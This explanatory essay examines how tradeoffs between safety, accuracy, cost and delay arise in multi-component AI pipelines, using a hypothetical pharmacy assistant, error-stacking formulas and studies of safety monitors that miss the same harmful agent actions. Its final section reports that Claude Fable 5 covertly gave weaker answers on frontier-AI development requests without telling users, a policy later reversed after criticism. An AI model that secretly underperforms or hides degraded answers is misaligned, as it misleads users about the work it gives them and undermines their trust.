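# Who owns the tradeoff in AI pipelines built from single-objective components

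## Pipelines, components and the question of who sets the balance

A compound AI system uses several components together, rather than a single model, to perform a task. The components can be language models, search tools, filters, ordinary program code or people who review hard cases. When they run one after another, engineers call the system a pipeline. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025) survey methods for tuning these systems in *Compound AI Systems Optimization* and note that the field has no universally accepted definition of them. Researchers also use "multi-agent system", "language model pipeline" and "language model program" for much the same thing.

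Every component affects how safe, accurate, fast and cheap the finished product is, and improving one of these qualities can worsen another. A stricter filter stops more harmful requests but also turns away more harmless ones. A cheaper model makes more mistakes. When separate teams manage separate components, each with its own target, the balance results from all their settings, perhaps without anyone having chosen it.

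### Why companies build products from parts

A company that uses a single model gets the same combination of accuracy, delay and cost for every request. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) reports tests of eight models on 100 school mathematics problems. No model combined high accuracy with low cost or short delay. Yet a small model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, solved 78% of the problems, and the models that could solve the rest cost up to a hundred times more per question. A company that used the strong model for everything would therefore overpay on the 78% that the small model could solve.

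The usual remedy is a router, a component that decides which model handles each request. Gravara and colleagues built a question-answering system with a router and a document search. It cost 27% less than using GPT-4o-mini alone and scored 2.5 points lower on a 100-point accuracy scale. Their system for spotting objects in drone video cut delay by 60% and cost by 71%, but lost 3.3 points of accuracy. The models in these prototypes are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact savings will have changed, but requests still differ in difficulty. No measurement settles whether the savings justify the lost accuracy.

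Separate parts are also easier to replace. *DrugRAG* (2025) adds a document search to existing language models that answer pharmacy questions. One model picks out three to six medical concepts from the question, the software looks them up in drug references, and the answering model receives up to 200 words of evidence along with the question. Nobody has to retrain the answering model, so a pharmacy could change the reference source or the model without changing the other.

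The same separation lets specialists take responsibility for the parts they understand. Pharmacists can keep the drug documents current without understanding the router, and security engineers can tighten a filter without changing the model behind it. Amazon describes its Health AI assistant as having a core agent that talks with patients, sub-agents that handle particular jobs, auditor agents that review conversations as they happen, and "sentinel" agents that monitor the system. Different tasks can go to different models.

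### A pharmacy's assistant

Health products of this kind are already heavily used. The Canadian retailer Loblaw launched a health chatbot in September 2026 that received more than 100,000 questions in its first week, according to The Canadian Press' *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI* (2026). The chatbot's information about medicines comes from product monographs, the official descriptions of approved drugs.

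A hypothetical pharmacy chain has a similar assistant and load. Each customer question passes through five components, and the chain judges each component's team on one measure.

| Component | What it does | What the chain judges its team on |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Blocks questions that look dangerous | Share of harmful questions stopped |
| Router | Picks a small, cheap model or a large, expensive one | Model cost per question |
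| Document search | Fetches passages from official drug information | Seconds the search takes |
| Answering model | Writes the reply, in its small or large version | Accuracy, as pharmacists grade it |
| Output check | Looks for errors in the reply and sends bad ones back | Share of wrong answers caught |

*Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an output check of this sort, in which a separate auditor agent searches the web for official warnings about any drug the answering agent proposes. If the proposal is rofecoxib for osteoarthritis, the auditor finds that the drug left the market in 2004 over heart risks and sends the answer back for another try. Each extra try makes the reply safer, slower and more expensive. At the pharmacy, the output check's team would get credit for the added safety and the router team would be charged for the added expense, but no team would be held accountable for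 the longer wait. No measure in the table counts the customers who ask something harmless and get no answer.

### Objectives, thresholds and exchange rates

An objective is a quantity that a team tries to maximize or minimize, as the router's team does with cost. A constraint is a limit that must hold whatever happens to the objective, such as a reply time of five seconds that the pharmacy might insist on. Amazon's rule that Health AI must at least match clinicians on safety-critical decisions before release is also a constraint. A router team told only to cut costs will send nearly everything to the small model, but a team that must also keep accuracy above 95% will send less to it.

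A threshold is the score above which a component acts. The pharmacy's input filter scores each question from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks, and blocks everything above, say, 0.8. Wherever the threshold is set, the filter will make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item wrongly blocked, as when a parent asks for the largest safe dose of a fever medicine for a toddler and the filter blocks the question because it resembles one about overdosing. A false negative is a harmful item wrongly let through, as when someone asks in innocent-sounding words how to get a controlled painkiller without a prescription. "Positive" only means that the filter flagged the item. Google teaches the distinction between the two errors with a spam filter, where a false positive is a legitimate email in the spam folder.

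Lowering the threshold stops more harmful questions but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 of the week's 100,000 questions are harmful. At a threshold of 0.8, the filter stops 800 of them and blocks 500 harmless questions. At 0.6, it stops 900 and blocks 2,500. The pharmacy has stopped 100 more harmful questions and left 2,000 more customers without an answer, which is 20 harmless questions blocked for each additional harmful one stopped. This ratio is the exchange rate, the amount of one good that the pharmacy gives up for a unit of another. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would stop another 30 harmful questions and block another 3,000 harmless ones, a rate of 100 to one. A team that settles on 0.6 has accepted the first rate and refused the second, even if nobody calculated them. And since the chain judges the filter's team only on harmful questions stopped, the team has no reason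 of its own to stop at 0.6 rather than go lower.

A tradeoff point is a setting that improves one quality of a system while worsening another. The term comes from software architecture. *The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method* (Kazman, Klein and colleagues, 1998) gives the number of servers as an example, because adding servers can make a system faster and more reliable but also give attackers more places to break in. Kazman and colleagues wrote that designers make such tradeoffs "consciously or unconsciously".

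At the pharmacy, the number of passages that the document search sends to the answering model is a tradeoff point. In Gravara and colleagues' question-answering system, three passages raised accuracy by 3.2 points over none, but more than ten lowered it again by adding irrelevant text. Cost rose with every increase, by 42% at five passages and 163% at twenty. The best number also depended on the router: five when it sent only plainly easy questions to the small model, and fifteen when it sent most questions there. A search team therefore cannot find its best setting without knowing how the router is set, and has to look again whenever the router team changes that.

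One way to bring an exchange rate into the open is to write it into a score for the whole system. Lee and colleagues describe a compound system, Φ, as a network. Each component has parameters, which may be numbers or the text of a prompt, and conditions determine which connections are live for a given question. Tuning then means finding the system with the highest average score on N test questions:

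maximise over Φ: (1/N) · Σ μ(Φ(qᵢ), mᵢ)

Here qᵢ is a question, Φ(qᵢ) is the system's answer, mᵢ is whatever a grader needs (the correct answer, for instance), and μ is the grading rule, which returns a single number. If μ rewards only correct answers, a system that costs ten times as much and gets one more question right counts as better. A company that cares about money could instead score accuracy minus λ times cost, which would make λ the explicit exchange rate between the two. Lee and colleagues find that methods which redesign the network itself often ignore running costs, though a few have begun to penalise them. People also still choose a good deal by hand, including prompts and layouts. However much of the search a company automates, someone has to choose μ, and the pharmacy has five measures but no rule for combining them.

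The balance can also change while a system is running. *Compass* (2026) presents software that works out several complete configurations in advance and switches between them as conditions change, trading accuracy against speed. A pharmacy using such software might give its customers a different balance on a busy Monday morning than on a quiet Sunday, without anyone changing a setting.

### What owning the tradeoff can mean

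Owning a tradeoff can mean setting the exchange rate between objectives, being able to see its effects, or answering for them afterwards. These roles can easily fall to different people.

Setting the rate requires tradeoff authority, the recognised power to fix it for the whole system and change components to match. The pharmacy's filter team lacks this authority because it can move its own threshold but cannot tell the router's team to spend more on hard questions.

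Seeing the effects takes information from several teams. The filter's team knows how many questions it blocked. Somebody has to read a sample to learn how many were harmless, then match the filter's records against calls to the pharmacy counter to learn what happened to those customers. A manager can have full authority over the rate but lack the time or data to judge it.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) adopts a standard definition of accountability, under which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. A Canadian tribunal acted as such a forum in a 2024 case that *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) includes in a table of public incidents. Air Canada's chatbot had invented a refund policy, and the tribunal held the airline liable even though the airline had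 argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The airline's liability does not mean that anyone there had decided how often the chatbot was allowed to be wrong.

Philosophers hold that blame depends on both control and knowledge. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, unless his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he threw away the operating booklet without reading it. An engineer who cuts the router's budget without knowing that the small model is weaker on drug interactions is in much the same position, and the strength of the excuse depends on what documentation the company provided.

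Iyer builds the separation into a framework for engineering managers, which maps components to the roles accountable for them, maps roles to the actions they may take, and lists the events a team can observe. In one scenario, an alarm goes off and no role has the power to roll the system back. In another, each component's output varies within its permitted range, but the variation grows along the chain, and "No party in the chain owns the compounding." Both scenarios come from a scoring exercise, and Iyer did not observe working teams. The exercise assumes that teams running AI agents lack named owners for what happens between components. It explains how such a gap would do damage but does not establish how common the gap is.

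Interviews with engineers suggest that the gap is real. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws on 2023 work by Widder and Nafus, who describe how building in modules can lead people to accept responsibility only for the components they directly control. Even careful work on every component would not be enough. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can arise from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and stay hidden until the system is in use. That paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Nguyen and colleagues are less hopeful. From a literature review and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they conclude that some arrangements contain no party capable of answering for the outcome, and that no effort will produce one until the arrangement changes.

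### The question

All five of the pharmacy's teams could hit their targets this week, and the assistant would still turn away twenty customers for each extra harmful question it stopped and give weaker answers with each dollar saved. These tradeoffs involve the assistant as a whole, and no team's targets include them. That leaves the question of what determines the balance when each team owns only its own part.

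Defaults could set the balance, as when nobody changes the threshold of 0.8 that the supplier gave the filter. The order of the components could also set it, since a question that the filter blocks never reaches the router or the drug documents. It could be set by whoever changed something last, like the engineer who cut the router's budget on Friday. An executive might set it deliberately. Customers might set it if the pharmacy lets them choose between a quick answer and a careful one, and a regulator might set it by forbidding certain errors. More than one of these can affect the same system.

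## Why parts that each meet their target can give a poor whole

The pharmacy's teams can each meet their own targets and still produce a poor assistant, partly because small errors accumulate along the pipeline and teams that set their thresholds separately can weigh the same harm very differently. Separate objectives can still work well under certain conditions, but somebody has to connect them.

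### How errors accumulate

Suppose the pharmacy buys four more input filters from different suppliers and runs all five in a row. Each may wrongly block up to 2% of harmless questions. (These figures are invented.) A harmless question gets an answer only if it passes every filter. If the filters' errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more or less likely, the chance of passing all five is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. The five together block 9.6% of harmless questions, and every team has met its target. For n filters that each wrongly block a share p, the formula is:

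share wrongly blocked = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ten such filters would block 18.3%. To keep the chain of five at 2%, the pharmacy would have to limit each filter to about 0.4%.

The share of harmless questions that the chain blocks depends on how much the filters' errors overlap. If all five filters block the same 2%, the chain blocks only 2%. If no two filters block the same harmless question, it blocks 10%. Independent errors would block about 9.6%, which is close to the worst case for customers with harmless questions.

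Missed harms behave in the opposite way, because a harmful question gets through only if every filter misses it. Independent filters are very good at preventing this, and correlated ones are much worse. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their errors:

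both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.5% of the time. In the worst case, the weaker checker shares all of the better one's errors, and both are wrong 5% of the time. The same formula gives the share of harmless questions that both filters wrongly block, but the pharmacy needs the share that either filter blocks, which is p₁ + p₂ minus that overlap. The table applies the formula to two invented filters that each miss 20% of harmful questions and wrongly block 2% of harmless ones.

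| Correlation between errors | Harmful questions that pass both | Harmless questions that at least one blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 2.0% |

A modest correlation more than doubles the missed harms but barely reduces the wrong blocks. The correlation on harmful questions can also differ from the correlation on harmless ones.

Measurements suggest that checks do miss the same cases, at least when the checks are language models. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on 560 AI agent actions that they should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. Pairing one judge with a set of fixed text-matching rules worked better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed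 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The rules and the judges presumably fail on different actions because they work in different ways. The advantage of combining them shrank on a set of risky commands from another team, where every check missed most cases, and Yang did not test attackers who adapt to the checks.

Using a second model from a different company does not help much. Yang found no clear benefit from mixing vendors. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly under a second method of reading the models' judgments. Better models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models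 were more likely to agree on the same wrong answer.

There is less evidence on false positives, but it suggests that they overlap less. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compares five language models that look for signs of cyberattacks, and finds that most models rarely raise the same false alarm. This helps a company that acts only when several models agree, but a company that blocks whenever any model flags an action will get nearly all their false alarms. In Yang's data, the rules and one judge each raised false alarms on 17 of 246 harmless actions and shared six of them, so together they would have blocked 28. Four other judges shared at most one false alarm with the rules.

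Stacked filters can therefore miss the same cases while their false alarms add up. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that the best pair of monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, flagged 1.8% together. Karne also found that when a pair's combined false alarm rate was limited to 1%, flagging every prompt that either monitor flagged never beat using the best single monitor at the same limit.

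A team can even improve its component without improving the system. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when referrals to a human counted as misses. A team judged on that rate would have reported a 20% improvement. But when combined with any three of the four judges, the improved rules caught nothing that the old rules had not, because the judges were already catching the extra cases.

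The combined side effects of several components are sometimes minor. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defenses around an AI agent's memory, using only harmless conversations. Two never blocked anything and added nothing to the text the model had to process. The other two increased that text by 1.5% and 3.0%, and all four together increased it by 4.5%. None caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of a few percentage points.

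In the same experiment, one defense's effect looked much larger when counted by question than by memory. It screened memories as the agent retrieved them and dropped 2.2% of those it judged. Each question drew on ten memories, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. Independent drops would have affected about 20%, so the drops were somewhat concentrated in the same questions. A reviewer found a reason in the content for only two of 50 sampled drops. Before the final runs, Bhowmik also found that this defense failed on every question because wrapping the four defenses around one another had cut it off from the memory store.

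### What a threshold implies

Adding up errors shows how many harmless questions the pharmacy turns away, but not whether that is too many. That depends on how bad a wrong block is compared with a missed harm, and anyone who sets a threshold has in effect made that judgment.

To see why, suppose the filter's scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the questions scoring 0.3 really are harmful, 80% of those scoring 0.8, and so on. Let cFP be the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless question and cFN the cost of missing a harmful one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. For a question with score s:

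expected cost of blocking = (1 − s) · cFP

expected cost of letting it through = s · cFN

The pharmacy should block the question when blocking has the lower expected cost. At the right threshold t, the two costs are equal:

(1 − t) · cFP = t · cFN

Rearranging gives the threshold, and with it the exchange rate:

t = cFP / (cFP + cFN)

cFN / cFP = (1 − t) / t

A threshold of 0.1 is right only if a missed harm is as bad as nine wrong blocks. A threshold of 0.5 treats one missed harm and one wrong block as equally bad. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that the costs can include wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. Only their ratio affects the threshold, so the pharmacy only has to decide how many turned-away customers would be as bad as one missed overdose, without putting a dollar figure on either.

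Medical researchers use the same reasoning to infer from a patient's choices how he weighs one error against another. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He therefore considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The ratio changes quickly at low thresholds. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* covers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert. At 5%, a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 30% it counts only 2.33 times as much.

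The pharmacy's scores are not calibrated, so the formula cannot give its real exchange rate. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 blocked 20 harmless questions for each extra harmful one, which means only about 5% of the questions in that range were harmful. If the scores were calibrated, 60% to 80% would have been. At the threshold of 0.8, the formula gives a rate of 0.25, which would mean the pharmacy treats four missed harmful questions as no worse than one wrong block. No pharmacist is likely to accept that. The pharmacy can find its real rate only by having people review questions near the threshold.

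Such errors in the scores can make a system worse than no model. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* mentions a model for deciding on prostate biopsies that underestimated the risk of cancer. Doctors would have done better to ignore it and biopsy every man at elevated risk. Inaccurate scores can still be useful if they rank cases correctly, and Elkan recommends that users of such classifiers find a working threshold by experiment.

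### Two filters with different exchange rates

Suppose the pharmacy has two calibrated filters, one for questions from its website and one for questions from its phone app. The website team has set its threshold at 0.1 and the app team at 0.8, which imply exchange rates of 9 and 0.25. Each team may have good results by its own measure, since the website filter misses few harmful questions and the app filter rarely blocks a harmless one.

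The pharmacy could improve both results by changing the two thresholds slightly. It would release 100 website questions that score just above 0.1, of which about 10 are harmful and 90 harmless. It would also block 100 app questions that score just below 0.8, of which about 80 are harmful and 20 harmless. These numbers are also invented.

| Change | Missed harms | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Release 100 website questions | +10 | −90 |
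| Block 100 app questions | −80 | +20 |
| Total | −70 | −70 |

The pharmacy now misses 70 fewer harmful questions and wrongly blocks 70 fewer harmless ones. It still blocks the same number overall, and neither classifier has improved. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one measure better and none worse. Swapping n questions this way reduces both kinds of error by n times the gap between the thresholds, here 100 × 0.7. The gains shrink as the gap narrows and stop when the thresholds are equal.

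Neither team could have found this improvement on its own. The website team would see 10 more harmful questions get through, and the app team would see 20 more customers turned away. If the chain judged the website team on missed harms and the app team on wrong blocks, both would have reason to object. Someone has to be able to see both streams and change both thresholds, which is the basic reason to tune moderation thresholds jointly.

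The argument depends on calibrated scores and equally severe harms. If a missed harm on the website is much worse, perhaps because people order controlled drugs there, the website should have a lower threshold. The gap between 9 and 0.25 would be justified if a missed harm on the website were 36 times as bad as one in the app and wrong blocks were equally bad in both. The pharmacy would also need enough questions near each threshold to make the swap. If the website's scores understated the danger while the app's overstated it, the two teams might already have the same real exchange rate.

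Once the gap is gone, someone with tradeoff authority still has to choose the common threshold. Both filters could use 0.2 or both could use 0.6, and in either case no swap between them would reduce both kinds of error. The lower threshold would miss fewer harms but block more harmless questions.

### When separate objectives are enough

The pharmacy may not need one team to run everything. If it announced that a missed harm was as bad as nine wrong blocks, each filter's team could minimize its wrong blocks plus nine times its missed harms. Both teams would arrive at a threshold of 0.1 without speaking to each other. Teams can use announced rates like this to coordinate other choices too.

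Suppose the pharmacy allows its output check and document search five seconds between them. In this invented example, x₁ seconds of checking add U₁ = 4√x₁ points of quality to the answer, and x₂ seconds of searching add U₂ = 2√x₂. The square roots mean that each extra second adds less than the one before. A manager announces a price p for each second, and each team picks the time that maximizes its own benefit minus what it pays:

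U(x) − p · x

The checking team should buy time until a little more is worth only its price, p per second. To that team, a little more time is worth 2/√x₁ points per second, so it asks for x₁ = 4/p² seconds. Similarly, the search team asks for x₂ = 1/p² seconds. Together they ask for 5/p² seconds, which equals the five available when p = 1. Checking then gets four seconds and searching gets one, for a total of 8 + 2 = 10 points. Dividing the time equally would give about 9.49 points.

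The manager can find this price without knowing either formula. At a price of 2, the teams ask for only 1.25 seconds in total, so the manager lowers the price. If each change is a tenth of the gap between the time requested and the time available, the price goes from 2 to 1.63, 1.31, 1.10, 1.01 and then 1.00. If the price had started too low, the teams would have asked for too much time and the manager would have raised it.

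Mathematicians call this method dual decomposition. In *Notes on Decomposition Methods*, Boyd, Xiao and colleagues (2008) trace the general idea of splitting up large problems this way to the 1960s, and compare the coordinator's job to adjusting prices in a market until supply equals demand. They also describe a more direct method, primal decomposition, in which the coordinator hands out the resource itself. If the pharmacy started with 2.5 seconds for each team, a little more time would be worth about 1.26 points per second to the checking team and 0.63 to the search team. The manager should therefore move time from searching to checking until the two values are equal.

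The practical advantage of handing out time directly is that the teams never exceed the five seconds. With prices, they can exceed it while the manager is still adjusting them. At a price of 0.5 they would ask for 20 seconds, which is too slow to test on customers.

The final price also measures the tradeoff. A price of 1 means that a little more time would improve answers by about one point per second. *Allocation of Fungible Resources via a Fast, Scalable Price Discovery Method* (2021) derives the same result for computing jobs that share resources, where each price is approximately the gain in total benefit from one more unit of a resource. An executive could use such a price to decide whether faster servers would be worth their cost.

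But the manager who adjusts the price does not choose the tradeoff, because the two benefit formulas and the five-second limit determine the result. If an executive gave searching as much weight as checking by changing its formula to 4√x₂, the same procedure would give each team 2.5 seconds. If the executive instead kept the original formulas and raised the limit to 20 seconds, checking would get 16 seconds and searching would get four. Whoever chooses the benefits and the budget therefore owns the tradeoff, even if that person never sees a price. A company could have software learn a local reward for each component, but somebody would still have to choose the goal of the whole system.

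*WNOS* (Guan, Bertizzolo and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for wireless networks that makes this division of work explicit. A network designer writes one objective for the whole network, such as maximizing the data it carries or minimizing energy use, along with any limits. Software then splits the problem and writes a control program for each device. The devices act on local information, but the designer can change how the whole network behaves by editing a few lines of the central program. The pharmacy's five separate measures did not come from a common objective, so there is no reason to expect that together they will serve one.

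### Where prices fail

Prices are guaranteed to work only under fairly strict conditions. Chen, Lau and Cheng (2011) state a standard set in *Distributive Network Utility Maximization (NUM) over Time-Varying Fading Channels*. Each part's benefit must depend only on its own choices and have diminishing returns, as the square roots do. The shared limits must have a similarly regular shape, and some allocation must meet them with room to spare. Under these conditions, there is a single best allocation, and the right prices lead to it.

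Even then, conditions can change faster than the prices. Chen and colleagues found that in wireless networks where the quality of each connection keeps changing, the allocation settles near the moving best answer without reaching it, and can break the limits along the way. A pharmacy adjusting its prices through a busy Monday morning could have the same trouble.

A more basic difficulty is that components interact. A good document search prevents some errors that the output check would otherwise have caught, so the two teams may both take credit for the same improvement. Suppose this overlap reduces the total benefit by √(x₁x₂) points. The teams do not see the overlap in their own measures, so they still settle on four seconds and one, which is now worth 8 points. Giving all five seconds to the output check would be worth 8.94. The price leads to the best split for the benefits the teams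 measure, but those benefits omit the overlap.

When filters run in sequence, the second is useful only for catching what the first lets through, so its value depends on the first filter's threshold. This is why Yang's extra rules could improve their own score yet add nothing overall. Gravara and colleagues found a similar dependence in their question-answering system, where the best number of documents changed with the router's setting.

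Adding more prices can sometimes deal with interactions. Fu and van der Schaar (2008), in *Decomposition Principles and Online Learning in Cross-Layer Optimization for Delay-Sensitive Applications*, considered how to send video packets before their deadlines with limited energy. One price covers the energy that all packets share. Further prices between neighboring packets account for how much longer the next packet must wait when one takes longer to send. When packets also depend on each other's contents, the method works through them one at a time, repeatedly, accounting for each one's effect on the others. Something similar might work at the pharmacy, but somebody would first have to find out which components affect each other and by how much, and five components have ten possible pairs.

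Prices also work poorly for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to use a small model or a large one. These choices are a common example of a non-convex problem, in which part of a change may bring none of its benefit. Suppose two components would each gain 6 points from a large model that takes three seconds, and nothing from a shorter run. They share five seconds, so only one can use the large model. At any price below 2 points per second, both teams ask for it and need six seconds in total. At any higher price, neither asks. At exactly 2, both teams are indifferent, and nothing ensures that only one will ask.

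*Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification* (2019) studies when prices can enforce a chosen allocation in cases like this, including those where choices are limited to whole numbers. It links the existence of such prices to strong duality, meaning that the best achievable result equals the bound that the prices give. The two differ in the pharmacy's case, where the bound is 10 points at a price of 2 but the best result achievable in five seconds is 6. The manager would therefore have to give the large model to one of the two components directly.

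## Safety filters: thresholds, safety margins and fallback models

The pharmacy's input filter scores each question and blocks any that score above a threshold. AI companies' safety classifiers also use thresholds, but they check more than the customer's question and often pass a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a useful example because Anthropic adjusted the balance between safety and usefulness several times within five months, and public records show what prompted most of the changes.

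### How a filter handles a request

A company first has to define what its filter should block. For Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of rules separating allowed content from blocked content. It then trained a small model on examples based on those rules (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a cybersecurity filter with two stages. First, a probe, which is a classifier that uses very little compute, checks all traffic using the main model's activations, the numbers that model computes internally while processing text. The probe sends anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

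Anthropic modeled this design on an earlier filter. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* gives figures for that one. Its probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and the final score is a weighted average:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × second classifier's score

Suppose the probe scores an exchange 0.9 and the second classifier scores it 0.3. The final score is 0.63, so a threshold of 0.6 would block the exchange and a threshold of 0.7 would let it through. The design saves money because the expensive second stage runs on only about one exchange in 18. But a harmful exchange that the probe misses never reaches the second stage, so the probe has to use a low threshold for flagging.

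The filters check everything the model reads, including files, stored memories and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. If the pharmacy used Fable 5 as its large model, the document search could trigger a block by fetching a passage about toxic doses, even if the customer had asked an innocent question. The search team might not know that its choice of passages affected how often the assistant refused to answer.

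In Anthropic's own apps, most flagged requests are answered by a less capable Claude model, called a fallback. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, which may trigger the filter again because the flagged message is still in the conversation. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

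Developers who build on Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses the model, get no fallback by default. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that a blocked request returns the usual success code, with "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. Software that checks only for error codes would miss the refusal. Developers can turn fallback on but have to do so in every request, including those from retry buttons and helper agents.

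### Accuracy and delay

Every check takes time, and the more elaborate ones can take several seconds. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, compared 22 guardrail setups: five open-source tools, five commercial services, and four general language models, each used as a moderator with three sets of instructions. They ran each setup on five collections of attacks and five collections of legitimate prompts, some of which looked harmful. Their main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a setup misses harmful prompts or blocks legitimate ones.

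The fastest tool took 0.038 seconds per prompt, and the slowest, Mistral Large with instructions to reason step by step, took 8.86 seconds. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning raised the score on one collection of attacks from 0.925 to 0.983 but lowered the score on harmless prompts that look harmful from 0.963 to 0.821. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it raised the same attack score only from 0.982 to 0.986, while the delay grew from 2.2 to 8.6 seconds. Microsoft's Azure filter had perfect scores on three of the collections of legitimate prompts but scored 0.010 on the same attack collection, roughly what a filter would get if it let nearly everything through.

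Kumar and colleagues conclude that every gain in safety reduces usefulness or speed, but some of their results contradict this. Enkrypt AI's service beat Guardrails AI's on all ten collections and was about seven times faster, so a company that switched from Guardrails AI to Enkrypt AI would lose nothing on these measures. However, the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, and the fastest tool in the comparison also appears to be theirs, so an independent test would be more convincing.

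Those models are now old, and filters have improved. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the two-stage system on which Anthropic based Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. When Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. It also used less than a fortieth of the computation needed by a single large classifier that read every exchange. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1% and describes the system as harder to break than its predecessor. Better engineering can therefore make filters safer and more useful while reducing computation, but the company still has to decide where to set the threshold.

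### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful, and calls this the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the example of cybersecurity, where the filter is meant to block these as well as clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders might make.

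Safety filters have a margin partly because classifiers make mistakes near the boundary and partly because some people try to trick them. If the margin is wide, someone who gets slightly past the filter will usually obtain only something within the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous.

A company can widen the safety margin by lowering the threshold or by training the classifier to cover more topics. Anthropic took the second approach with biology and started with a classifier that blocked almost the whole subject. To narrow such a margin, a company can teach the classifier finer distinctions. Unlike raising the threshold, this might reduce false positives without letting more harmful requests through.

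Fallback also makes a wide safety margin less burdensome for users. Under the threshold formula, the filter should block anything with at least a 10% chance of being harmful if a missed harm is as bad as nine refusals. If a weaker model's answer is only a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal, a missed harm is as bad as 45 fallbacks, and the threshold drops to about 2%. This reasoning does not apply to API customers who have not set up fallback, because their users still get a refusal. It also does not help users whose tasks only the stronger model can do.

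### How the balance moved on Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, because of the damage it could do in the wrong hands. On June 9, the company launched a successor in two versions built on the same underlying model. It offered Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to vetted partners and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. Anthropic set a much wider safety margin for cybersecurity than in any previous launch, and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. It conceded in the announcement that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

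Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see. If a request concerned developing frontier language models, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic made the answer less effective. In the original wording, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this was estimated to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Researchers objected within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, found the covert loss of access "appalling", and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic soon announced that it would make the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff".

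Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, also quotes the company's explanation for that tradeoff. The company said a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it for weaknesses and it has to be robust, while a hidden one can target fewer requests and wrongly catch very few. Anthropic had therefore been able to launch earlier, with fewer false positives, by not telling users when they were getting a worse answer. After the reversal, users could see when flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, and the spokesperson warned that they might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

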